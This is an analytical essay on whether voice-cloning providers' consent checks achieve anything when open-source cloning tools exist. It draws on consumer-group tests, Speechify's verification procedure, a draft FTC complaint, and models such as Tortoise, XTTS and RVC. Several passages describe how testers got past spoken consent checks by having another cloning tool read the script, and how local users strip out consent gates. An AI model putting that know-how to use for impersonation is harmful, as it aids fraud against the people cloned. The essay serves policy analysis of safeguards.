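# Can provider consent checks work when open-source voice-cloning tools exist?

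## How voice-cloning services check consent

Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to make a computer speak in that person's voice. Film companies use it for dubbing, publishers use it for narration, and people who have lost the ability to speak can use it to talk in their own voice again. Impostors also use it. Before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, voters received automated calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for the non-profit group Consumer Reports, Brookman (2025) traces that clone to a political consultant and a magician who used ElevenLabs, a commercial service.

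Providers such as ElevenLabs run voice-cloning models on their own servers and let customers use them through a website or a programming interface (API). Some providers use consent checks, which are steps to establish that the person being cloned has agreed. Critics call these checks futile because anyone can download an open model, one whose trained weights are public, and clone a voice with no check at all. The strength of that objection depends partly on what the checks achieve when nobody bypasses them.

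### From a recording to a voice

A cloning model starts as a general text-to-speech model, which its developers train on thousands of hours of speech from many speakers. This training encodes in the model's weights how text maps to sound and how voices differ. To clone a new voice, the software converts a short recording of the person into numbers and feeds them to the model with the text to be spoken.

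*Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system of this kind. An encoder turns each second of audio into 25 lists of 64 numbers, so a 20-second recording becomes about 32,000 numbers. The model takes in these numbers along with the text and generates more of the same kind, 0.16 seconds of audio at a time, and a decoder turns them into sound. The model's weights don't change. Saygili and colleagues call the result an instant clone. Their service can make one from as little as three seconds of audio, though 20 to 30 seconds works best.

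To measure likeness, a separate network reduces each recording to a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Two recordings of the same person should give embeddings that point in nearly the same direction. The similarity of two voices with embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $a\cdot b/(\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, which is 1 when the directions coincide and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Instant clones of four speakers had an average similarity of about 0.65 to real recordings of the same people.

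Fine-tuning goes further by continuing the model's training on recordings of one speaker, so that the likeness is stored in the model's weights. Saygili and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model with one to five minutes of speech, which took about two minutes on a single data-centre processor. This raised average similarity for the four speakers from 0.65 to 0.77. They warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05, but this gain is 0.12. They did not run a listening test with a large panel, so we can't tell from the scores how many relatives a clone would fool, with or without fine-tuning.

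For consent, where the model runs matters more than the method. A provider's customer sends a recording and text to the company's servers and gets audio back. Because the customer never holds the weights, the company can set whatever conditions it likes. Alania-2's makers, for example, sell access and keep the weights. With an open model, the whole process runs on the user's own machine. In *Clone Your Voice*, Devs clones his own voice with Chatterbox, a free model that can run on a laptop without a cloud service.

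### Ticking a box

The simplest consent check is self-attestation, in which the customer declares, usually by ticking a box, that they have the right to clone the voice. The provider does not verify the declaration, so the check does not stop anyone who is willing to lie. It may still help a little by reminding honest customers to think about permission and by giving the provider a false statement to hold against dishonest ones later.

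It was also the most common check in Consumer Reports' March 2025 study. The group picked six companies that had free or cheap tools and represented a range of safeguards. Its researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each company's tool, using publicly available audio. According to Brookman, they did so easily with four, all of which relied on self-attestation. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required the customer to speak a specific phrase first. The table combines Brookman's account with prices that NBC Miami published at the time.

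| Company | Consent check | Name or email enough to open an account | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | No | $5 |
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Yes | Free |
| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Yes | Free |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Yes | Free |
| Descript | Spoken phrase | Yes | Free |
| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase | No | $1 |

Knowing the customer and checking the speaker did not go together. ElevenLabs took money but no evidence of consent, and Descript did the reverse.

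Accounts differ on how many of the six companies had inadequate safeguards. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* lists four as failing to take basic steps. NBC Miami counted five whose safeguards were easy to get past, and rated only Descript's "somewhat effective". Both counts are right, because four companies had no technical check and the researchers defeated the one used by a fifth, Resemble AI. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "implemented robust safeguards to prevent the creation of deepfakes".

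The study chose its six companies for variety, so "four in six" is not an estimate of the rate across the market. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the study relied partly on companies' own reports and that not all of them replied. The study does establish that in early 2025 a member of the public could clone someone else's voice on several well-known services without meeting a technical obstacle.

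### Reading a phrase aloud

In a spoken consent check, the speaker reads aloud a sentence that the provider has just made up, and software compares the recording with that sentence and with the voice to be cloned. The idea is that someone can find plenty of a stranger's voice in a podcast or holiday video, but almost certainly won't find that sentence there.

*Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes a compact consent check. For each session, a language model writes a new sentence of about 20 words in which the speaker agrees to the cloning and names the model that will do it. It also writes a neutral sentence to add phonetic variety. Cloning starts only after a speech recogniser confirms that the speaker has said the right words. In the demonstration, the consent recording is also the sample for the clone, so nobody can give consent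 in one voice and submit a sample of another.

A service that accepts a separate sample needs an extra comparison to close the same gap. Speechify, best known for software that reads text aloud, now has one in the API it sells to developers. Its *Voice cloning consent* distinguishes "asserted" consent, where the developer's software only sends a name and email address, from "verified" consent, where the speaker has to take part. *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the verified procedure, in which each step rules out something different.

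To clone a voice with Speechify, the developer's software sends the speaker's full name and receives a phrase for the speaker to read. The phrase works once, only for that customer, and expires after a short time, so neither an old consent recording nor an ordinary recording of the person will work for a new clone. The name is whatever the customer types, and Speechify does not describe checking it against an identity document.

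The speaker then reads the phrase, and the customer uploads the recording along with the sample. Speechify rejects files that are silent, unreadable or contain too little speech. This step requires the speaker to take part, whereas under the old procedure their voice could have been cloned without their knowledge. However, Speechify only receives a file and does not witness the reading.

Speechify then transcribes the recording and compares the transcript with the phrase it issued. This excludes unrelated speech by the right person, but it doesn't verify who is speaking. A transcript contains only words, so it would match no matter who read the phrase.

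In a speaker match, software compares the voice in the consent recording with the voice in the sample and refuses the clone if they differ. This stops a fraudster who reads the consent phrase in their own voice, but it also rejects an agent who reads it for an actor, even with the actor's permission. Cloned speech may pass because it is made to resemble the speaker's voice. Neither the speaker match nor a check of the spoken words can establish on its own that a living person spoke the phrase. Hugging Face acknowledges this limit in its own design, which it calls "not foolproof", and suggests adding checks on where the audio came from.

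Finally, Speechify keeps the recording, with the name, as the consent record for the voice. If the person later objects, the recording provides evidence beyond a typed name and address. It shows that a voice like theirs read a particular phrase, but no such recording can show whether they understood what the clone was for or felt free to refuse.

Speechify's guide gives no error rates for its speaker match, but Saygili and colleagues report them for a similar check in Alania-2. The speaker reads a random Turkish sentence, drawn from about three million combinations and valid for 15 minutes, and the embedding of the reading must match the uploaded recordings. At a similarity threshold of 0.45, they report that the match rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and accepts 0.45% of impostors.

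Those low error rates come from tests on only 13 volunteers. The impostor figure is based on 2,460 pairs of recordings from different speakers, so it corresponds to about 11 wrong acceptances. The figure for genuine readings is based on 84 pairs. A single rejection would be 1.2%, so 0.5% cannot be a plain count and perhaps comes from a fitted curve. More importantly, there is no sign that any of the volunteers were trying to sound like someone else, so the rates measure how well the match tells ordinary people apart but give little evidence of how well it resists deliberate deception.

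Alania-2 also shows that a provider can have a decent consent check but apply it to only part of its service. Fine-tuned clones require a live reading because they reproduce a voice closely. For instant clones, the user only has to state that the speaker has consented, and the service stores the statement. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge that nothing else prevents misuse of instant clones, and that they have no specific policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. They plan to extend live verification to instant clones. Until they do, the weaker check covers the clones that need the least audio, which are the ones a stranger with a few seconds of someone's video would want. The difference in likeness (0.65 for instant clones, 0.77 for fine-tuned ones) is much smaller than the difference in how strictly the service checks consent.

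### The complaint against Speechify

Having a speaker read something aloud counts as a spoken consent check only if the software then makes the comparisons. This distinction is central to a dispute over Speechify's consumer products. On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, announced a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general that it had prepared with UCLA law students. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026) covers the regular Speechify app and Speechify Studio, a suite for making voiceovers. The testers opened accounts on free and paid tiers and cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure.

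Studio had a script for the speaker to read and a tick box with a space for a name, but neither stopped the testers. The federation's legal argument is that customers prompted to read a text aloud will reasonably take this for verification, so presenting it that way is deceptive if it does not verify consent, regardless of any harm to the person cloned. The federation also contends that Speechify had known since the Consumer Reports study that self-attestation was inadequate, and notes that the company never answered Consumer Reports' questions. All of this is a detailed allegation by an advocacy group asking for an investigation, and a regulator might see the facts differently.

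On 13 August, 17 days after the federation's announcement, Speechify said it would end unverified cloning through its API, and it did so on 23 September. According to Speechify's changelog, every version of the API now refuses cloning requests that include only a name and an email address. Speechify normally gives 12 months' notice of such changes but gave about six weeks for this one, explaining that cloning a voice without checking the speaker's consent was a safety liability.

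Speechify's notices do not mention the complaint, and the order of events is weak evidence that it caused the switch-off. The federation tested the app and Studio, but the new rule governs the API, and Speechify's notices do not extend it to the other two products. Speechify may well be using both the strongest check it describes and the weakest check the federation found. The rule also does not apply retroactively, so voices that developers cloned under the old procedure, which relied on a typed name, still work.

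### Knowing the customer

Identity and payment checks provide information about the customer, whereas a spoken phrase is evidence about the speaker. Consumer Reports wants providers to collect customers' credit card numbers, names and email addresses so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to whoever made it. These checks help mostly after a fraud has occurred, or by deterring customers who expect to be traced. But a customer who passes them can still clone a former spouse's voice without permission.

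Speechify allows cloning through its API only on paid plans, and blocks cloning requests from certain jurisdictions based on the IP address of the server making the request. Developers can optionally attach an anonymous identifier for each of their users, so that Speechify can block one abuser without cutting off the developer.

How well payment identifies a customer is debatable. The federation complains that Speechify requires only an email address to sign up, so nothing connects an account with a real person. But according to Studio's own description, cloning is available only to subscribers, from $19 a month, and subscribers normally leave some payment record. The federation's proposed remedies would link the customer to the speaker. They include live audio or video confirmation from the voice's owner and approval from the owner's own account. Either would be a stronger check than a card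 number because it would involve the person with the most to lose.

### Where a check runs

A consent check works only on the servers that run it. While a speaker has a test sentence pending, Alania-2's API refuses to synthesise that sentence for anyone, but people can still synthesise it with another model. Hugging Face publish their consent gate as code for people to copy and adapt, and anyone running it on their own machine can remove it. Resemble AI, one of the two companies in the Consumer Reports study with a technical check on its own service, also makes Chatterbox, the model that Devs used. Grace Gedye, who wrote the study, acknowledged in Claburn's report for *The Register* that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but she still thought it worth pressing American companies to do better.

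## Why open tools are said to make the checks futile

Critics of consent checks take Gedye's concession much further. Their argument runs:

1. Free tools clone voices well enough to do harm.
2. Nobody can recall these tools once people have downloaded them.
3. Impostors whom a provider turns away will move to a tool that has no check (displacement).
4. Consent checks therefore burden honest customers and stop nobody who matters.

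What open tools can do, and whether anyone can withdraw them, are matters of record. That impostors blocked by a provider's check will switch to those tools is a prediction, and people who make the argument mostly assume it. The argument also holds only if nearly all of them switch. If even one in five gave up for good, the check would still prevent some impersonation.

The argument was already current in February 2023, when the Associated Press observed in Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023) that free, open-source software could do what commercial tools did, so paywalls "aren't an impediment". Its reporters used a free online model to make audio meant to sound like the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told them that even tracing the people behind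 fake audio wouldn't undo the harm: "The damage is done." Another interviewee, Malik, said of putting the genie back in the bottle, "We can't do it." Neither was talking about consent checks in particular, but a consent check has the same weakness as a paywall because both apply only to the provider's own service.

The Decoder's *Open-source voice cloning model "Voice Craft" steamrolls over OpenAI's ethical concerns* applies the same reasoning to OpenAI, which had restricted its own cloning model, Voice Engine. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the company Rembrand had published VoiceCraft, an open model that needs three seconds of audio to clone a voice. In The Decoder's view, this made OpenAI's restrictions "seem irrelevant".

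A reader called ZennyKenny raised the complaint about honest customers in the comments under Hugging Face's post on its consent gate, arguing that a check probably can't both prevent misuse and let developers work quickly.

### Tortoise TTS

James Betker released the text-to-speech model Tortoise in 2022, working alone and at his own expense. *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (Betker, 2022) describes training it on eight consumer graphics cards with about 50,000 hours of speech, most of it from audiobooks and podcasts he had collected from the internet.

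The user supplies a text and at least three clips of the person speaking, each about ten seconds long. An encoder turns each clip into a list of numbers and averages the lists, which captures the voice's pitch and pace and even a lisp or a stutter. One network then generates many spoken versions of the text in coded form, and another scores how well each version fits the words. A decoder turns the highest-scoring versions into spectrograms, which chart the strength of each frequency over time, and a final network converts the spectrograms into audio.

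*TorToiSe* got its name because it was slow at first. Betker wrote on its Hugging Face page that it needed an NVIDIA graphics card and took two minutes to generate a medium-length sentence on an old data-centre model. Later versions are much faster. According to a newer guide reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, generating ten seconds of speech takes about three seconds on a card with 4 GB of memory.

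Betker had doubts about releasing Tortoise. Some of the outputs made him wonder whether he had "an ethically unsound project" on his hands, and on the Hugging Face page he gives five reasons for going ahead:

- Tortoise was good at reading books and poetry but poor at other kinds of speech.
- Its training data contained no public figures, and its imitations of them would not fool most people.
- A larger model with more data could probably overcome both limits, so he was keeping the details of the training to himself for the time being.
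- He was also releasing a detector, software that judges whether a clip came from Tortoise.
- If "a tinkerer with a BS in computer science" could build this on a computer worth about $15,000, then any motivated company or state could too, and he preferred that everyone know what was possible.

The last of these applies the futility argument to the release of a model instead of a check on its use. The argument is weaker there than it seems. Some states and corporations can train their own cloning models, but a tick box or a spoken phrase is meant to stop people such as a vengeful former partner, who could not have built Tortoise but could download it.

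The detector was built only for Tortoise's output. It correctly classified every clip in the project's own folders, but Betker told users to treat its result only as a "strong signal", because people can fool such software and it can wrongly flag real speech.

As a further precaution, Betker withheld the network that converts recordings into the codes Tortoise learns from. Fine-tuning requires this network but generating speech does not, so users could make instant clones but not fine-tuned ones. *Why can't TorToiSe be fine-tuned?*, an early 2023 blog post by the programmer 152334h, quotes his explanation. Betker wrote that a fine-tuned Tortoise "can be easily used to make deep-fake voiceovers of people", such as a fake podcast with Joe Rogan and Steve Jobs, and described withholding the network as "de-weaponizing it, to an extent".

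Five days after publishing that post, 152334h announced in *Dumped Blog Ideas* the release of code for fine-tuning Tortoise. Betker's decision to withhold a component had probably delayed most users by some months. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to build limits into an open model, because the component was hard to replace and he had withheld it only from users of his own model.

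### Coqui XTTS and its licence

Coqui, a Berlin start-up founded by former Mozilla employees, released XTTS in September 2023. *XTTS* (Casanova, Davis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model builds on Tortoise but is faster and multilingual. The user again supplies text and a voice sample, but the sample can be much shorter. At the launch, Coqui (2023) advertised cloning from three seconds of audio, though its *ⓍTTS* page specifies six.

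An encoder turns the sample into 32 lists of 1,024 numbers. Tortoise used a single list, but Casanova and colleagues found that this produced worse clones when the model had to handle many languages. A language model then predicts coded speech from the text and these lists, and a decoder that also receives a speaker embedding turns the result into audio. The output can be in a different language from the sample, so a user can make an English speaker talk in Polish or Korean. The language model and decoder together have about 470 million parameters. At four bytes each, these take up just under 2 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary gaming graphics card.

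In English, clones made from three to eight seconds of speech had an average similarity of 0.64 to the real speaker, against 0.90 for genuine recordings. These scores cannot be compared with those for Alania-2, because Casanova and colleagues computed their embeddings with a different network. Fine-tuning on about ten minutes of speech from each of eight people, many of them well known or with unusual voices, raised similarity from 0.59 to 0.72 when the clones spoke other languages. Someone who fine-tunes XTTS at home gets this closer likeness, and no company can ask where the audio came from.

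XTTS is an open model, but Coqui's licence permits only non-commercial use of the model and the audio it generates, such as research, hobby projects and "private entertainment". In *License*, a Hugging Face discussion, mrfakename asked whether a more permissive licence might follow. Coqui's staff said they had no such plans and pointed commercial users to a paid licence or the company's API.

The licence has no terms about the person whose voice a user clones. A business that clones its founder's voice for an advertisement breaks the licence even if she consents. A hobbyist who secretly clones a neighbour's voice for private amusement may well comply with it, whatever other laws apply. Using XTTS for profitable fraud also violates the licence, but that is unlikely to deter a fraudster.

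Coqui shut down before it could enforce much. Analytics India Magazine's *Conversational AI Startup Coqui Shuts Down* reports that the company told subscribers its servers would go offline on 11 December 2023 and announced in January that it was closing. Co-founder Eren Gölge said the open models would remain on GitHub and Hugging Face.

The documentation for Coqui's software still offers the second version of XTTS, in 17 languages and under the same licence. Researchers have also uploaded an identical copy of the weights to Hugging Face, as *XTTS-v2 pinned mirror for cond-DIM*, so that their results stay reproducible even if the original "disappears". But Local AI Master's *Is XTTS v2 / Coqui TTS Free for Commercial Use?* (2026) points out that the company's closure left nobody to sell a commercial licence, so a business that wants to follow the rules can no longer pay to do so.

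Coqui's shutdown is a clear test of the claim that nobody can recall open tools. The company chose when to end its paid service, where it could have run a consent check. Its model weights are still available nearly three years after it closed.

### RVC

Tortoise and XTTS turn text into speech, while voice conversion changes live or recorded speech so that the same words come out in another person's voice. The best-known free tool for this is Retrieval-based Voice Conversion (RVC), which appeared in March 2023.

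RVC users train a model for each voice, so they first need recordings of the target. LightricksResearch's *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI*, a copy of the project that includes its instructions, recommends at least ten minutes of speech with little background noise. Once the model is trained, someone speaks or sings, and a network reduces the performance to features that capture the sounds of the words but little about who is speaking. The software replaces these with the closest matches among features from the target's recordings, so that less of the performer's own tone remains. A decoder then produces speech in the target's voice with the performer's timing and intonation.

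Training runs "even on relatively poor graphics cards", and the user controls it from a web page on their own computer. To set it up on Windows, the user only has to unpack a downloaded file. Companion software converts the speaker's voice live, so a fraudster impersonating someone on a telephone call can talk and react naturally without typing each reply.

The need for ten minutes of clean speech limits whom a user can imitate. Podcasters and politicians have published far more than that, but many private people haven't. RVC's licence imposes no such limit and permits commercial use. Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval-based-Voice-Conversion-WebUI* entry records 28,260 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like. That is a lot of interest for a speech tool, but people have also used RVC to make cartoon characters sing pop songs, and the star count doesn't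 separate them from users who imitate real people.

### Open models and apps in 2026

Newer open models have improved on XTTS, but not by enough to make it useless. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (Arata and Kurihara, 2026) presents a four-billion-parameter model with public weights that can clone a voice from a short clip without further training. In Japanese, its clones were closer to the real speaker than those of XTTS (0.68 against 0.62). In Korean, the two models were practically level (0.75 and 0.74), though the new model had not been trained on any Korean.

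Licences vary as much as they did in 2023. Chatterbox, Resemble AI's open model, has the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use. MindStudio's *Is Breeze TTS 2 Free?* reports that businesses may use the code of another recent model freely, but that its weights are only for research and non-commercial purposes.

Developers who address consent usually do so by making a request of users. Arata and Kurihara urge anyone deploying T5Gemma-TTS to consider verifying consent and adding a watermark, an inaudible signal that lets software recognise generated audio later. *M5-TTS* (2026), which introduces a small multilingual model, includes an ethics statement saying that use "should require appropriate authorization from the represented speaker". This is sensible advice for a company building a service, but someone running a downloaded model alone decides whether to follow it and doesn't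 even have to declare that they have consent.

Desktop apps have greatly weakened one objection to the futility argument, which is that running these models takes patience and some knowledge of programming. Botmonster Tech's *Voicebox clones your voice and gives it to Claude Code* (2026) reviews a free app that runs seven speech engines from one window, including Chatterbox and Qwen3-TTS, the reviewer's pick for cloning. Some of the seven offer only ready-made voices. Voicebox installs like any other program and makes a clone from a few seconds of audio. It works with all the common makes of graphics card and can also run on an ordinary processor, though it will be slow on an old laptop.

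The recordings, the models and the finished speech all stay on the user's computer. This protects the privacy of people who don't want to send their voice to a company, but it also means that no company sees whose voice is being cloned. Botmonster Tech's walkthrough covers installing the app, downloading an engine, recording a sample and testing the clone, and it doesn't include a consent check.

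By the end of August 2026, people had downloaded Voicebox about 1.9 million times. That total covers 25 versions, so someone who installed every update is counted 25 times. The app also does dictation, and many users may want only that. Even so, the claim that local cloning is only for specialists is hard to defend.

### Why users can leave out a consent gate

Hugging Face's consent gate is an attempt to bring a spoken consent check to open models. The program around the model keeps the model from starting until the speaker has said the right words.

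The weights work just as well without that rule, so a user at home can delete it or load the weights into a program that never had it. A provider can also enforce Hugging Face's advice to take the consent recording straight from a microphone and not accept uploaded files, but a user running the software on a private computer can turn that requirement off.

One reader of Hugging Face's post commented that they had added more languages and rebuilt the gate around XTTS, running it on their own machine.

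The gate is still useful because a developer who wants to offer cloning responsibly can copy it instead of inventing a consent check. It will bind that developer's customers as long as it runs on the developer's servers, though it can't bind the developer. The futility argument is right that the gate does nothing to stop people who intend to misuse an open model at home.

### Open models on websites

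Many people use open models without ever downloading one. For *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* (2024), Proof News tested eight cloning tools, most of them free, including a website called VoCloner. The site's only requirement related to consent was a brief set of terms limiting it to non-commercial use.

Proof News names Coqui as the company that built VoCloner, but Coqui had switched off its own servers about six months before the test. Someone else was probably running XTTS, whose licence has the same non-commercial condition, on a public website. lucataco's *xtts-v2* also offers the model on Replicate, a service that runs open models for a fee, where users can try it in a browser with six seconds of audio. It has been run 2.6 million times. Tortoise has had a demonstration page on Hugging Face too. No one needs a graphics card or technical skill to use such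 pages.

Websites that run open voice-cloning models make consent checks easier to evade, as critics argue, because a blocked customer only has to open another tab. But the operators of these websites are also providers, and they can run consent checks just as Speechify can. They could therefore block some of the open-tool use that critics describe as unstoppable.

The rest of the test covered commercial services and showed how one provider's weak check can undermine another's stronger one. ElevenLabs only asked users to tick a box on its $5 plan but required a spoken test on its $99 plan. The testers got past the spoken checks at Descript and Veed, a video-editing service, by having a different cloning tool read the script into the microphone. PlayHT made this especially easy because it placed few limits on its free version. Only Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, handled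 each request individually and required a signed agreement with the person.

Veed's co-founder Sabba Keynejad called the trick "an unrealistic use case". He argued that anyone intent on harm would "have already achieved their goal" with the first tool, and would have no reason to clone the clone on a service that requires registration and verification. This is a fairly persuasive defence of Veed. But here a company that runs a check is also stating the displacement premise, that the people it most wants to keep out will already have found what they need elsewhere.

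Keynejad wanted other companies to add their own security measures, so that people would have fewer services to turn to. He did not conclude that checks are futile. His approach might have worked with PlayHT, and perhaps with whoever was running VoCloner, but it would not affect a copy of XTTS on somebody's laptop.

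## What friction, scale and quality leave for the checks to do

The critics assume that people whom a consent check blocks will get their clone elsewhere. How much misuse the checks prevent depends on how often that happens, and on two other proportions. Let $h$ be the share of misusers who start at a provider with checks, $b$ the share of those whom the checks block, and $s$ the share of the blocked who then succeed with another tool. The share of misuse that the checks prevent is

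$$h \times b \times (1-s)$$

Suppose 100 people want to clone a voice without permission. If $h$ is 0.7, 70 of them first try a provider with checks. If $b$ is 0.8, the checks block 56 of those, and if $s$ is 0.5, half of the 56 find another way. The other 28 give up, so the checks prevent 28% of the misuse. These values are invented, as are the others in the table.

| Situation | $h$ | $b$ | $s$ | Misuse prevented |
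|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Nearly all blocked users succeed elsewhere | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 3% |
| The checks are easy to fool | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Most misusers start with open models | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8% |
| More providers adopt checks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50% |

The checks are futile only if $s$ is close to 1, or if $h$ or $b$ is close to 0. Nobody seems to have measured any of these. Tests by Consumer Reports and Proof News showed that a determined person can get past some spoken checks, but they didn't measure how many misusers would think of trying.

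$s$ includes blocked users who move to another provider that only asks them to tick a box, as well as those who download an open model, which is the case critics usually picture. If most blocked users go to such a provider, $s$ will fall and $h$ will rise when that provider adopts a proper check. The last row of the table shows how large this effect could be.

The checks can also become less effective against repeat offenders. Someone who fails at one provider and succeeds with an open model will probably start with the open model next time, which lowers $h$ for this group.

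### Counting people and counting clips

The formula treats every misuser alike, but misusers differ in how many clips they make and whether a check stops them. In a second invented example, 95 casual users make one clip each and five organised users make 100 each, or 595 clips in total. A check that stops all the casual users and none of the organised ones removes 95% of the misusers but only 16% of the clips. If it prevents only 28% of the casual misuse, as in the first example, and still none of the organised misuse, it removes about 4% of the clips.

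Defenders of the checks can therefore correctly cite the first percentage and critics the second, but neither figure measures harm. Brookman describes a high school athletic director in Maryland who reportedly cloned his principal's voice to make a recording full of racist and antisemitic remarks, after the two had discussed the director's poor work. That single clip may have done more damage than a hundred scam calls to people who hung up.

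### Friction

Friction is the effort, money and knowledge it takes to get a clone some other way. Defending consent checks on this ground requires showing only that some people won't make the effort or don't know that the alternatives exist. The best evidence would come from cases where investigators identified the tool, but these are few. The best documented is the fake Biden robocall.

Steven Kramer, a political consultant, arranged for thousands of New Hampshire voters to receive the call two days before the primary. He wrote the script and hired an acquaintance to clone the voice, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. At a Senate hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press, Senator Richard Blumenthal said the acquaintance was a street magician with world records in spoon bending, not a "computer whiz".

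Szabo (2024), in *Testimony of Carl Szabo*, told a House committee that Pindrop, a company that sells voice authentication, had compared the audio with samples from more than 120 speech generators and was over 99% confident that ElevenLabs' technology had produced it. Within days ElevenLabs had traced the clip to a customer and suspended the account, according to an unnamed source in Fortune (2024).

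In May 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2024) proposed fining Kramer $6 million for spoofing, which means making a call appear to come from someone else's number. He would have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist. Fortune later reported that he also faced more than two dozen criminal charges. The FCC imposed the fine that September, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of every criminal charge, though he had admitted creating the calls, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports.

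When the Biden robocall went out, RVC had been free to download for about ten months and XTTS for four, but the magician used a commercial service. A spoken consent check would have required Biden to read out a sentence, or a clone good enough to pass for him. ElevenLabs' $5 plan still had no such check five months later.

This is decent evidence that people without technical skills start at a provider even when free alternatives exist. We can't use it to estimate $s$, because nobody blocked the magician. If a provider had, he might have given up or tried the next website. Blumenthal told the hearing that such tools were "free online, available to everyone".

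We also can't estimate $h$ from cases like this one, because investigators are more likely to solve a case when a provider is involved. ElevenLabs had an account to look up, but if Pindrop had matched the clip to an open model, investigators would probably have learned only the model's name.

Brookman told the Senate more broadly that in the "vast majority" of the cases he described, scammers used commercially available tools, many of them free or very cheap, rather than creating their own. He gave no count. He also compared these scammers with people who build their own tools, not with people who download open-source ones such as Chatterbox. His claim is probably true, but it supports the friction argument less than it first appears to.

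He addressed the open-source objection when discussing a different safeguard, a duty to label AI-generated content. He conceded that bad actors would remove the labels or "turn to smaller, malicious, or open-source platforms", but thought the duty worthwhile for the people it might deter. Gedye argued much the same about consent checks in *The Register*. In *eWeek* she called the checks "basic steps" and claimed only that they make it "harder to clone someone's voice without their knowledge", not that they prevent it.

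Brookman wants regulators to hold providers to a similarly modest legal standard. As he describes it, the Federal Trade Commission acts when a company fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. His example is Qchex, a website that let customers create cheques on any bank account without showing that they controlled it. The commission won its case even though forgers had other ways to make cheques.

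By that standard, even the 3% in the table might justify a check, provided the burden is small. For most honest customers, the check takes half a minute of reading aloud. But people who have already lost the ability to speak and want their voice back from old recordings can't read the phrase, so a provider that wants to serve them needs another way to establish consent.

Friction also decreases over time, as apps like Voicebox show. A misuser who would have given up in 2023 may not give up today, so an estimate of $s$ from that year, if anyone had made one, would be out of date.

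### Scale

Organised fraudsters can put more effort into setting up open-source voice-cloning tools than a person working alone. FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis* summarises a congressional estimate that scam centres in Burma, Laos and Cambodia run up to 150 industrial-scale operations with as many as 300,000 trafficked workers, which would be about 2,000 people per operation. An organisation of that size can buy a few gaming graphics cards and find someone to set them up.

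It might still prefer a provider for convenience. A provider's customers don't have to maintain hardware, can generate many clips at once, and get a large choice of voices. According to letters from Senator Maggie Hassan, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), ElevenLabs offers thousands of voices in dozens of languages, and a rival, LOVO, offers more than 500 in 100 languages. XTTS covers 17 languages.

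A fraudster who runs an open model has no account to suspend, and no company holds a record of what he made. He also doesn't need a provider to clone a voice during a live conversation. The security firm NCC Group found in 2025 that the means for real-time cloning are widely accessible.

A spoken consent check makes the provider even less attractive to such an operation because it applies to each new voice. A gang that telephones grandparents needs a different clone for every family, so it would have to defeat the provider's check every time, whereas it only has to set up the software on its own machine once. For the five organised users in the second example, $s$ is therefore probably close to 1, and the critics are right about them.

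The trade publication Biometric Update was right to say that ElevenLabs' fee is "not much of a barrier" to scammers. Low costs do matter to those who work in bulk, and Brookman cites research in which generative AI cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents. But voice fraud can bring in enough money to cover much higher costs. In Merrimack County, New Hampshire, police investigated dozens of scam calls in which criminals had allegedly used AI to alter their voices. According to the Joint Economic Committee, the calls deceived at least two residents, one of whom paid $5,000. At $5 each, clones for 50 families would cost $250.

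Voice cloning endangered rich targets before the best-known open tools, such as Tortoise in 2022, came out. Hassan's letters describe a British energy company that wired more than $240,000 in 2019 after someone used a cloned voice to impersonate a manager's boss, and a bank manager in Hong Kong who authorised $35 million in transfers in 2020.

A good deal of AI voice fraud doesn't involve cloning anyone. A romance scammer or a fake bank clerk only needs a pleasant voice that the victim has never heard. ElevenLabs' library includes what the company calls "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices". Consent checks won't stop a fraudster from using these, because the company supplies the voices.

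Providers do have an advantage in seeing patterns. The Consumer Federation of America complains that one user can clone dozens of voices on Speechify without the company intervening. A cap on new voices per account would hardly affect a vengeful former partner, who needs only one, but it would hamper a gang. It would work best alongside payment checks, so that the gang couldn't just open more accounts. Like the consent check, it would drive some gangs to run open-source tools on their own hardware.

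The available loss figures are of limited help in weighing organised fraud against casual misuse because they cover more than voice cloning. The FBI put reported losses to AI-related scams in 2025 at $893 million. News stories about voice cloning often quote this figure, but it covers scams involving AI "in general", as the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) makes clear. If the two totals are comparable, it is about 5% of the nearly $18 billion that *Americans Lost Nearly $18 Billion Last Year to Cyberscams* (Schneid, 2026) reports for the same year.

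Reported losses are also only part of the total. The House committee estimates that scams of all kinds, including unreported cases, cost about $196 billion, and the senator gives a figure of $260 billion in Marketplace's *Sen. Maggie Hassan on financial scams* (2026). Both are more than ten times Schneid's figure. Victims may not know whether the voice they heard was synthetic, let alone which software made it. So nobody can replace the invented 95 and five with real numbers.

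### Quality

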